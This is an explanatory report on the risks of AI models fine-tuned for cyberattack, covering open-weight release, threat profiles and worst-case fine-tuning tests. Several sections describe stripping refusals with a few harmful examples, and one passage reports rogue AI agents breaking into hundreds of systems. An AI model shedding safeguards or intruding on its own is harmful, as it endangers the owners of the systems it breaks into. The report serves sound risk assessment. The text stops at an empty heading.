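# Narrow AI models fine-tuned for cyberattack: judging and limiting the risk of their spread and misuse

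## What a narrow cyber model is and why its release cannot be undone

A narrow cyber model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model given extra training mainly for computer security work, such as finding software flaws, analysing malicious programs and writing exploits (code or input that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control). "Narrow" refers to the purpose of the extra training, not to size. The CyberPal 2.0 models in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) are small, with 4 to 20 billion parameters (learned numbers) each, while GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, builds on the company's flagship line.

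Anyone who makes such a model has to decide whether to release it, to whom and under what controls, and officials who regulate AI face a similar question. The question also applies to general-purpose models, which may be good at hacking even if nobody intended it, or may need only a little extra training to become so. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its general-purpose model Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

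Developers differ in how openly they release these models. OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved security customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Fortune). The CyberPal team said it would release its models as open source. The *MiST* (2026) team, which also trains models for security, plans to test for misuse before each release and may put the riskier material behind access controls. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close one that is already open. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem.

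### Weights, training and fine-tuning

An AI model of this kind is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The weights set how strongly each unit in a network of simple processing units influences the next. Training adjusts them repeatedly so that the model makes fewer mistakes, and everything the trained model can do depends on them. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it.

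The first stage, pre-training, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

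Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data. It is cheaper than the original training because it starts from a file that already encodes language, programming and a good deal about how computers work, and only has to adjust the numbers in that file for a particular use. The trainer may supply examples of good answers, or have the model attempt practice tasks with checkable results and reward its successes. A large developer may still spend heavily on labour and computing at this stage. But someone who downloads a finished model doesn't pay for the original training, so a small team can produce a specialised model it could never have trained from scratch.

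Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who obtained highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot by itself produce a model more capable than the best existing one, but it can spread some of a closed model's ability to other models without anyone obtaining its weights.

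### New skill and lost refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model better at security tasks. It can also make a model stop refusing tasks it could already do. People often say "hacking model" without specifying which of these they mean, but the difference matters a great deal when judging the risk.

Developers train most public models to decline harmful requests, but that training seems to leave the underlying ability largely in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites the argument that safety fine-tuning often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses existing capabilities without removing them. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an early demonstration. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat on ten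 harmful examples, at a cost of less than twenty cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models then answered a broad range of harmful requests on which they had not been trained, including requests for malicious code. The researchers concluded that the fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and added no new undesirable behaviour.

Both models are now long out of date, and the finding concerns only their willingness. It gives no reason to think that either model became better at writing malicious code. The same researchers found that training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the guardrails somewhat, so a company that adapts a model for its own business may erode the refusals without intending to.

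Adding skill is different because the training has to teach the model something that its weights do not yet hold. OpenAI has deliberately both added skill and reduced refusals in its security models. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as having additional cyber capabilities, including the analysis of compiled software without its source code, and as less likely to refuse legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a later model in the same series, is meant to perform better on specialised tasks, such as finding previously unknown flaws, and to refuse certain higher-risk requests less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* adds the aim of keeping the model within the scope a researcher sets.

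When a developer changes both a model's skill and its willingness to help, a before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret. If the fine-tuned model completes a task that the original did not, the original may have been unable to do it or merely unwilling. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of test tasks for security requests, therefore assesses whether a model complies separately from whether it succeeds. Inability and unwillingness also call for different responses. Removing the refusals from a model that cannot write a working exploit does not enable it to write one. A highly skilled model protected only by its refusals is a much more serious concern, because those refusals may be easy to remove.

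### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

*CyberDualEval* uses as an illustration a flaw from 2016 in PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers. Somebody first has to find the flaw and work out why it occurs. The next step is a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real but gives no further offensive ability. In this case, it is an input that crashes PHP while a diagnostic tool monitors its memory. An exploit then turns the flaw into an outcome an attacker would want, such as running code on the machine.

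The person who repairs a flaw and the attacker who exploits it need the same analysis. The repairer will usually also want the proof of concept, to check that the repair works. Some defenders need the exploit too. Shao notes that researchers may try to break into a server to see what an attacker could do with a flaw. Public software repositories also often use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently. Defenders and attackers differ in permission and intent, neither of which is visible in the code.

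Security specialists call this dual use, and it limits what training alone can achieve. A model that refuses every request an attacker might make also refuses people doing legitimate repairs. Axios reported that many defenders had encountered high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI built its permissive models partly in response. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has the same problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether such filtering can restrain offensive hacking, which is so closely tied to defensive security.

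When the content of a request doesn't show whether it is legitimate, the provider has to consider who is asking and what else that person has been doing, which is possible only if the provider can see its users. OpenAI reasons this way when it calls cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" and says the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model.

### What ends when the weights go public

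People can use a closed model only by sending requests to its developer's service, which runs the model on the developer's computers and returns answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Most developers of open-weight models keep back the training data and code, though many people still call these models "open source". Some closed providers let customers fine-tune a model through the service without handing over the weights, and Stanford HAI argued that this brings a closed model's risk closer to that of an open one. But a provider can choose not to offer fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, the documentation page for GPT-5.6-Cyber, lists it as "not supported".

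Most current safeguards work only while the model stays on the developer's own machines. The table combines controls discussed by Casper and colleagues; in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes matching access to capability; and in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

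| Safeguard | While the developer hosts the model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer decides who gets an account | Anyone can obtain a copy |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | Copies run out of the developer's sight |
| Filters on requests and answers | They run on the developer's servers | Users can switch them off |
| Rate limits and account bans | The developer can slow down or cut off a user | There is no account to restrict |
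| Updates to safeguards | One update reaches every user | Each holder chooses whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can stop the service or restore an earlier version | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Users may get round them but cannot edit the weights | Holders can train them away |

Anyone who holds the weights can also combine the model with others, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to tools so that it acts without supervision, and pass the result on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that none of this requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge. Attackers don't all need the skill to modify the model themselves, because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a single shared modified version can give many people a model with compromised safeguards. The technical difficulty of removing refusals therefore protects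 the public only until one capable person removes them and publishes the result.

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference. In April the company updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and Casper and colleagues later recorded over three million downloads of the model a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have released a corrected version, but it could not have replaced the copies already on other people's computers.

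Removing a model from the large hosting sites helps somewhat. Bengio and colleagues consider it a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though a determined person can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. They also warn that theft of a closed model's weights would create similar risks, possibly without any of the mitigations. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case of such theft.

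Some safeguards can be built into the model itself, for instance by choosing its training data carefully, and these travel with the file. UK AISI distinguishes them from safeguards that sit around the model. Built-in safeguards are worth having, but they are not permanent. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make removing them sufficiently laborious. Because corrections after release are so weak, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what developers do before release. A developer that publishes weights has to judge correctly both what the model can do now and what other people will be able to turn it into for as long as copies survive.

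### The case for open weights

Users value the same permanence that worries security officials. UK AISI describes an open-weight model as a dependable base that a provider cannot change or discontinue. An organisation can adapt the model to its own tasks and run it on its own machines, so sensitive data never goes to an outside company. This is useful to security teams, who are especially reluctant to send details of an unrepaired flaw to someone else's server. Tse and colleagues add that defenders who run their own models can respond to incidents faster and depend less on a handful of closed providers.

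Researchers also need the weights for some work on how models function internally and how to make them safer, and outsiders can test a developer's claims far more thoroughly when they have the model. Bengio and colleagues stress the benefit of access for people with fewer resources, including speakers of minority languages whom commercial developers may neglect. Wider availability also spreads economic and political power beyond a few firms.

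Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework by Tse and colleagues, is a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in the argument. But the official British and international assessments list much the same benefits, and few dispute that they are real. It is harder to judge how far they apply to a given release. Bengio and colleagues say that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous. A model tuned to write exploits does little for minority languages or medical note-taking, but the defenders who would use it have reason to want to host it privately and not depend on a provider. A developer has to establish case by case whether those defenders need open weights or could do the same work through vetted access.

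### Where the harm can come from

Harm can begin when someone deliberately builds or adapts a model for attacks. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) gives the example of Xanthorox AI, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025 and was built for offensive operations and designed to run on private infrastructure. Open-weight release is a separate source of harm, since a developer with no bad intent may publish a useful general model that others then use for attacks. The leading open models trail the closed ones by only months, so a capability that requires identity checks today may soon be available without them.

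Weak national controls are the third source. De Gregorio argues that rules such as the European Union's AI Act are better suited to closed systems, because many of the measures they call for depend on the developer still controlling the model. A model may also pass through several jurisdictions between its original developer and its final user, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have acknowledged that restricting open release is among the strongest safeguards available, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, but there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

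## Setting out who could misuse a model and what holds them back

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic argued in late September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Free availability is a reason for concern, but the size of the risk also depends on who would use the model and what has so far stopped them from doing the same harm. Security specialists call answering these questions threat modelling.

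Two guides describe how to do this for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a report on managing cyber risk that draws on discussions among those companies. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as a second public draft in January 2025. Its procedure starts from the attacker, so it works for small specialised models too, although the draft concerns large general-purpose ones. The legal definition the draft cites starts at tens of billions of parameters, well above the 4 billion of the smallest CyberPal 2.0 models.

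### The parts of a threat profile

NIST asks developers to draw up "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how much the model would help with each task, and the resulting harm. The Forum adds a search for bottlenecks, the steps attackers find hardest. When a model's weights may spread, the profile should also record how the attacker would get the model. The table combines these elements and applies them to a hypothetical criminal group.

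| Part of the profile | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group with some technical skill but nobody who can write exploits |
| Goal | Ransom payments from medium-sized companies |
| Route to the capability | The group downloads an open-weight model that someone else has fine-tuned |
| Stage the model helps with | Moving from one compromised machine to the rest of a company's network |
| Obstacle that remains | The group still needs a way into the network, and a way to collect the money without being traced |
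| Harm | Companies lose data and stop operating for days |

To identify the stage, the Forum recommends using existing descriptions of attacks, such as the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK, which break an attack into steps and techniques. A model may be excellent at one step and no help with another. NIST points out that causing public harm often requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with, and that attackers may already have better tools. A model therefore helps an attacker most when it removes an obstacle that nothing else available to them can remove.

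The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* reports that UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. This finding is useful because it specifies the kind of target, what the model can do, and what the attacker must still supply.

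One capability may need several profiles. NIST gives the example of automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a state might use quite differently. The Forum suggests working from past disasters, including the Morris Worm and NotPetya, which also show why the actor matters. Both programs spread themselves from computer to computer and disrupted large numbers of machines. A graduate student released the Morris Worm in 1988, while the American and British governments attributed the 2017 NotPetya attack to the Russian military. Measures that would stop a student, such as an identity check or the threat of prosecution, would do little to stop a military intelligence service.

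For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST's considerations include the number of people who might attempt the attack, their motives, the barriers already in their way, and how prepared society is to defend itself. NIST also recommends checking what happened after similar models were released and comparing earlier predictions with the results. Few developers can know in advance how many criminals will use a new tool, so this evidence is probably the best available check on the likelihood estimate.

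These profiles cover only deliberate misuse. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that rogue agents built by four large AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, broke into hundreds of business and government computer systems in 2026. If no person intended an attack, there is no attacker to profile, so the developer needs a separate analysis of how the model behaves when it acts on its own.

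### What a model changes for different attackers

The companies' own policies focus mostly on novices. The Frontier Model Forum found that almost all of its members' cyber thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a company takes extra precautions, concern help to people with less skill. Amazon's, for instance, refers to someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security. A narrow cyber model could give such a person specialist knowledge and troubleshooting help that would otherwise require years of practice or a skilled partner.

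A novice using the model still has to choose a worthwhile target, find a way to reach it, set up computers to operate from, and turn the access into money or some other gain. A novice may also fail to notice when the model is wrong or has left evidence behind. These difficulties should limit the damage most novices can do individually, but there are a lot of novices. The Forum leaves open how to treat uplift that is small for each person but large in total, as when thousands of minor attacks together overwhelm defenders.

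Established criminal groups already have much of what a novice lacks, including infrastructure and some means of collecting and laundering money. They are more likely to be short of skilled labour. A model that does some of this work could let them attack more companies at lower cost. NIST asks developers to count changes in scale and cost as new risk, even when the type of attack is old. One of Meta's thresholds covers widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, which need no advanced exploits.

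But removing one obstacle makes the next one more important. A group that can break into ten times as many networks doesn't automatically have ten times as many people to negotiate ransoms, or safe ways to move ten times as much money. More attacks also give the police more evidence. An assessor who multiplies a group's past earnings by how much the model speeds up its attacks will overestimate the harm, unless the model or some other service also helps with the later steps.

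Skilled teams, meaning people who can already find flaws and write exploits, don't need the model to make an attack possible, but it may save them time and let them pursue several targets at once. A test of whether the model can do what novices cannot will therefore miss most of its value to them. Breaking into a strongly defended network remains difficult, as does staying undetected inside one for months. The Forum acknowledges that company frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled and well-resourced attackers, although these may be capable of the greatest harm. It suggests that such attackers may get less immediate value from the tools and may pay more attention to international norms. Attention to norms is plausible for some government agencies but much less so for a skilled criminal team.

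Skilled teams also matter because they can supply other people. They can correct a model's mistakes, connect it to other software and fine-tune it further, then sell or publish the result. A profile limited to what the experts do themselves will leave out the people they equip.

States have the most resources, and their hackers have little reason to fear arrest, at least at home. Most states also don't need to make money from an attack. A leading cyber power may gain mainly speed from a narrow model. A state with a modest programme could gain much more, because it may have money and targets but too few specialists. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed a threshold for precautions that covers this case, a model that could "dramatically uplift" a moderately resourced state cyber programme. Company policies also cover states to some extent, since Microsoft's highest threshold includes well-resourced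 experts attacking hardened targets. Open weights also appeal to a state that is under sanctions or distrusts foreign suppliers, because nobody can withdraw them. But the model does not supply intelligence about an isolated military network, or protection against retaliation once the victim works out who was responsible.

Terrorist groups might fall into any of the first three levels of skill rather than forming a fifth. But people who want to cause destruction don't need to collect a ransom, and some are willing to be caught. An assessment that considers an attack unlikely because of the difficulty of cashing out and the risk of arrest may therefore be right about ordinary criminals but wrong about terrorists.

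### Four ways the capability spreads

The most demanding legal route is to fine-tune an open-weight model oneself. It takes computing power, suitable training material and people who know how to use both, which puts it within reach of skilled teams and states, and probably some criminal groups. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a safety test of this kind. Before releasing gpt-oss, the company fine-tuned the model on capture-the-flag tasks (security exercises with a hidden string to find) to see how capable it could become. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*.

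Downloading a version that someone else has already fine-tuned is far easier than fine-tuning a model oneself. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, that their makers had explicitly tuned to lack safeguards. These models had weakened refusals, but the count doesn't show that any of them had gained skill at hacking. For a novice, the practical obstacles are finding a suitable version and a computer that can run it.

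Theft matters most for models that developers keep closed because they consider them dangerous. NIST distinguishes such unauthorised access from unauthorised use of a legitimate account, such as by tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Account misuse can also give an attacker the model's capability, but the developer can still close the account.

To prevent theft, NIST recommends controls on moving very large files out of the developer's systems, limits on which employees can reach the weights, and a requirement that two people approve access. The last two guard against an employee stealing the weights or helping an outsider to do so. NIST also advises developers to wait until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft before building a model that depends on secrecy, and to adjust or halt development if that risk rises. This advice is especially important for narrow cyber models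 because the people most interested in stealing them are often good at breaking into computers.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, doesn't require stealing weights. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model by training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. The Decoder's article on the distillation allegation includes no response from Moonshot and no direct evidence of distillation, such as query records.

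The article offers a hypothesis linking the allegation to Kimi K3's test results. On exploit-writing tasks, the model averaged 32.2 percent, against 76.2 percent for the leading American models, though it did much better on general tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on answers that Anthropic's models gave to the public, those answers would have included few examples of advanced exploitation. Kimi K3 could then have learned general programming but missed the more dangerous skill. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the test, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers could hardly have reached or copied.

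This fits the results, but so do simpler explanations. Moonshot may have put less work into security training, or the exploit tasks may be harder and reveal a general lag that doesn't show up on easier tests. CAISI's measurements since early 2025 show Chinese models consistently behind American ones in cyber ability, and distillation need not be the reason. A better test would compare Kimi K3's performance on tasks that Anthropic's filters block with its performance on equally difficult tasks that they allow. If it lagged far behind only on the blocked tasks, that would support the hypothesis.

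If the hypothesis is correct, filters on a closed model limit what a competitor can copy as well as stopping individual attackers. That protection may not last long. In *The most significant finding is not necessarily that Kimi K3.1 Pro can*, a blog post written partly by ChatGPT, Hetzscholdt (2026) reports that UK AISI has since found a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about level with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks. Those simulations are a different test from the exploit tasks, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis about the earlier model, but it suggests that a developer can gain a missing skill by other means within months.

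### How separate mistakes combine

Several organisations usually have a chance to interrupt these routes. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how they might all fail to do so. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to the decisions that allowed it. This one considers mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack.

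One such sequence could begin when the developer of a narrow cyber model tests it without trying further fine-tuning, then publishes the weights. Someone removes the refusals and uploads the new version to a hosting site that doesn't review what it lists. A government agency learns how capable the model is but has no arrangement for alerting the site, or the hospitals and utilities whose software is exposed. A small group then downloads the modified version and uses it. NIST gives developers, hosting sites and government agencies each a part in preventing misuse, including monitoring and reporting by hosting sites and coordination by agencies. The risk is that each assumes another will act. The developer has the best chance of preventing misuse because only it could have kept the weights private, while the site and the agency could at most slow the spread or protect the targets.

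Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, told Pazzanese that an event counts as major if terrorists kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage. One of two predictions he described is that the harm will probably come by biological, chemical or cyber means, the three areas that companies and government institutes already test most. A first major attack in which AI helped mainly with conventional explosives would count against this prediction. But the paper's nine predictions explicitly cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so they cannot test whether those are the right areas to watch.

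The other prediction is more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model. Casper expects the attackers to have used either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. The prediction would be false if they used a closed model with strong safeguards, or an old closed model far behind the leaders. But after an attack, people will be tempted to call any safeguards that failed "poor", which would make the prediction almost impossible to disprove. To test it properly, someone would have to define "poor" beforehand, for example by listing which models had passed a specified outside test of their safeguards. They would also have to decide how to classify stolen weights, since a thief runs a closed model without most of its protections.

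The definition also leaves out most cybercrime. A ransomware campaign that cost companies two billion dollars would not count if the motive was money. Years without an event that meets the definition would therefore be weak evidence that criminals were gaining little from open models.

### Common errors in threat models

Assessors often make the mistake of describing a scenario without naming the obstacle that the model removes. "The model could help someone attack a power grid" may also be true of a search engine. The assessor should be able to say which step has stopped this attacker so far, and why the model would get them past it when existing tools do not. The Frontier Model Forum recommends identifying such steps partly so that developers can direct their safeguards at them. If a scenario doesn't identify one, the developer has nothing specific to protect. Omitting the obstacles that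 remain also distorts the assessment, because success at one stage then looks like a completed attack.

Another mistake is to treat the worst case as typical. The Forum's procedure usually begins with the most severe outcomes, which is a reasonable way to decide what to examine but not to estimate how often those outcomes will occur. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An assessor who plans only for a catastrophic cyberattack may overlook smaller, more likely harms. The opposite mistake, dismissing an outcome because it is rare, is just as possible. A rare outcome can still matter most to the decision if it is severe enough and nobody can recall the model. Estimating likelihood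 and severity separately, as NIST recommends, makes both mistakes easier to see.

Assessors also misjudge a model when they test it without the tools an attacker would connect to it. A model that only answers questions may look harmless, but the same model can do much more inside a program that lets it run commands and retry after a failure. For this reason, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold refers to a "tool-augmented" model. NIST advises testers to get the best performance they can through prompts, supporting software and fine-tuning, and to allow for attackers who could put in more effort than they did. Assessors should also consider the defender's tools. The Forum notes that simulated networks may contain no defenders, so a model that completes an attack there may fail against a company whose staff notice the attack and cut off the model's access.

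## Testing how much fine-tuning adds

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends testing open-weight models with the changes a malicious user could realistically make, including fine-tuning. Until recently, developers who published a model's weights reported mainly how often the model refused unsafe requests. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it objected that these figures describe only the released version, whereas an attacker can use an altered one.

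A released model's score can badly understate what its base model, the product of pre-training before any fine-tuning, could support. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Through further training alone, the company raised the score on one test of exploit development from 24.4 to 54.4 percent.

### How a worst-case fine-tuning test works

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, a developer fine-tunes a private copy of its model to be as dangerous as possible and measures what that copy can do before releasing anything. The result depends on how capable an attacker the developer assumes. OpenAI assumed a team with machine learning expertise, the ability to collect security material for training and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Few attackers fit that description, but one such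 team can equip many others, so it makes sense to plan for the strongest plausible attacker.

A score means little on its own, so the developer needs several comparisons.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The original model against a copy without refusals | Tasks the model could already do but declined |
| The copy without refusals, before and after security training | New skill |
| The trained copy against other open-weight models | What publication would add to the models anyone can download |
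| The trained copy against the best closed models | Whether it exceeds what an attacker might get by deceiving a closed model's provider |

Testers should give every model the same tools and time, and keep the final test tasks out of the training. They should repeat the runs, because scores in long security exercises vary a good deal by chance. Ideally, they would also fine-tune the rival open models, since an attacker could start from one of those just as easily. OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do this for every model.

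The test shows what one team achieved with one budget. Another team may get further, so the test can't establish the true worst case, despite its name.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI found little earlier work to build on, and its study appears to be the first of its kind that a major developer published alongside a model release. The researchers took a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and trained it further with the same methods OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They produced one version that almost never refused, and others trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

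For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, then tested it on a professional-level set they had held back. They also tested it on five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps. OpenAI rated four of the ranges easy and one medium, and expected a human professional could solve them all.

The training improved performance very little. The score on the professional tasks rose by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In the cyber ranges, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an exercise without hints.

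The researchers' explanation helps separate willingness from skill. Removing refusals could not raise the security scores, because the original gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. On one set of biology questions, however, the original model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts. Some of that gain therefore came from knowledge the model already had.

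In security, most failures came from general weaknesses in working independently. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. It already had extensive training in this kind of work, so the researchers weren't surprised that further training on security tasks added little. Web access didn't help much either. The model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent.

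An attacker can also let a model try the same task again and again. To estimate how much this would help, the researchers fitted a curve to their results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model that succeeds one time in ten needs 14 attempts for a 75 percent chance of success. With a lower α, each retry adds less. According to the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 percent of the professional set.

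Having to make 367 attempts is a bigger obstacle for someone trying to stay hidden inside a company's network than for someone searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws, who can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing. OpenAI's result is therefore more reassuring about live intrusions than about the search for new flaws.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI says on its web page for the study that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, OpenAI adds that the results led the researchers to believe the net new harm from release was limited.

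The security results alone don't show whether attackers could already download a model as good as gpt-oss. In biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, although they didn't fine-tune those three. In security they compared it only with o3. They reasoned that o3 was well below the High level, so a model weaker than o3 must be below it too. This argument is sound, but a somewhat weaker open model could still be more useful to a criminal than o3, because o3 is closed.

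OpenAI acknowledges that it may have underestimated what fine-tuning can do. It trained the model on a fairly small amount of material, which included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and connected it only to basic tools. The cyber ranges were also too hard to be informative, because a score of zero before and after training doesn't show whether the trained model got further into the exercise.

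The study's method is still a good guide, but later open models have surpassed o3, the model it used for comparison. In 2025 o3 could not complete even the easy ranges unaided, but British testers have since found that the open-weight Kimi K3 can attack weakly defended networks. A developer repeating the test today would need a much stronger comparison model and harder exercises.

### What small specialised models have achieved

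Research groups using smaller models have reported much larger gains. *Hackphyr* (2024) describes a model trained to play the attacker in a simulated network. *xOffense*, by Phung, Le and colleagues (2025), describes a model trained for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, by IBM researchers, describes the CyberPal 2.0 models, which are meant for defenders. The table gives one headline result for each.

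| Model | Parameters | Test | Before | After | Larger general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackphyr | 7 billion | Stealing data from an unfamiliar simulated network | 2% | 50% | GPT-4: 82% |
| xOffense | 32 billion | 33 penetration-testing tasks | 10 solved | 24 solved | Llama 3.1 405B: 10 solved |
| CyberPal 2.0 | 20 billion | Matching reported flaws to their underlying weaknesses | 69% | 87% | gpt-oss-120b: 80% |

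Hackphyr shows the largest gain, but its test is also the most artificial. The model chooses from a short menu of moves, such as scanning a network, exploiting a service or copying data, and the moves always work, so it never has to write an exploit or cope with one that fails. On the two simpler networks, fine-tuning raised the share of games won from 30 to 94 percent and from 24 to 89 percent. But a program that chose moves at random beat the untrained model on all three networks, which suggests that much of the training went into teaching the model to play sensibly at all.

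Against a simulated defender that reacted to repeated or suspicious moves, Hackphyr's win rates fell to 60, 44 and 23 percent. On the middle network, a simple learning program with no language ability won 71 percent of its games against the same defender, more than either Hackphyr or GPT-4. The program had an advantage because the network addresses stayed the same in every game it played. Even so, because such a program can win this test, the results are weak evidence of how a model would perform in attacks on real companies.

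Stratosphere IPS's *AI Attackers in Your Pocket*, a later summary by the same researchers, says that organisations can get close to GPT-4's performance with a model they run themselves. The claim is fair for the simplest network but not for the hardest, where GPT-4 won 82 percent of its games and Hackphyr won 50 percent. When Hackphyr failed, it often got stuck repeating the same safe move.

xOffense is stronger evidence, since the model had to produce commands for real security tools. Eleven of the 33 tasks involved publicly known flaws in real software, and here the training raised the number solved from three to six. The model also became more consistent. Across five runs, it completed 61 percent of the smaller steps that make up the tasks, compared with 23 percent before training.

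The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B is harder to interpret. Llama ran inside an earlier penetration-testing program, so its score reflects that program as well as the model. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which solved seven tasks, are also old models, and a current general model with no security training might do as well as xOffense. Phung and colleagues warn that some of the gain may come from peculiarities of the training material. They add that their tests had no active defences and did not measure stealth.

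Most of the tests in CyberPal 2.0 consist of questions about threats, software flaws and countermeasures, and none had the models carry out attacks. On these questions, the four models averaged 7 to 14 points more than general-purpose versions from the same families. The largest model also beat OpenAI's o1 and Google's security model Sec-Gemini v1 at matching flaws to weaknesses, but it did slightly worse than before fine-tuning on two of the nine tests. In a more practical exercise, identifying attackers' techniques from real threat reports, the four models gained only 3 to 9 points. The IBM team says it avoided training offensive skills, and these results give little indication of how well the models could carry out attacks.

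### More training on the same base

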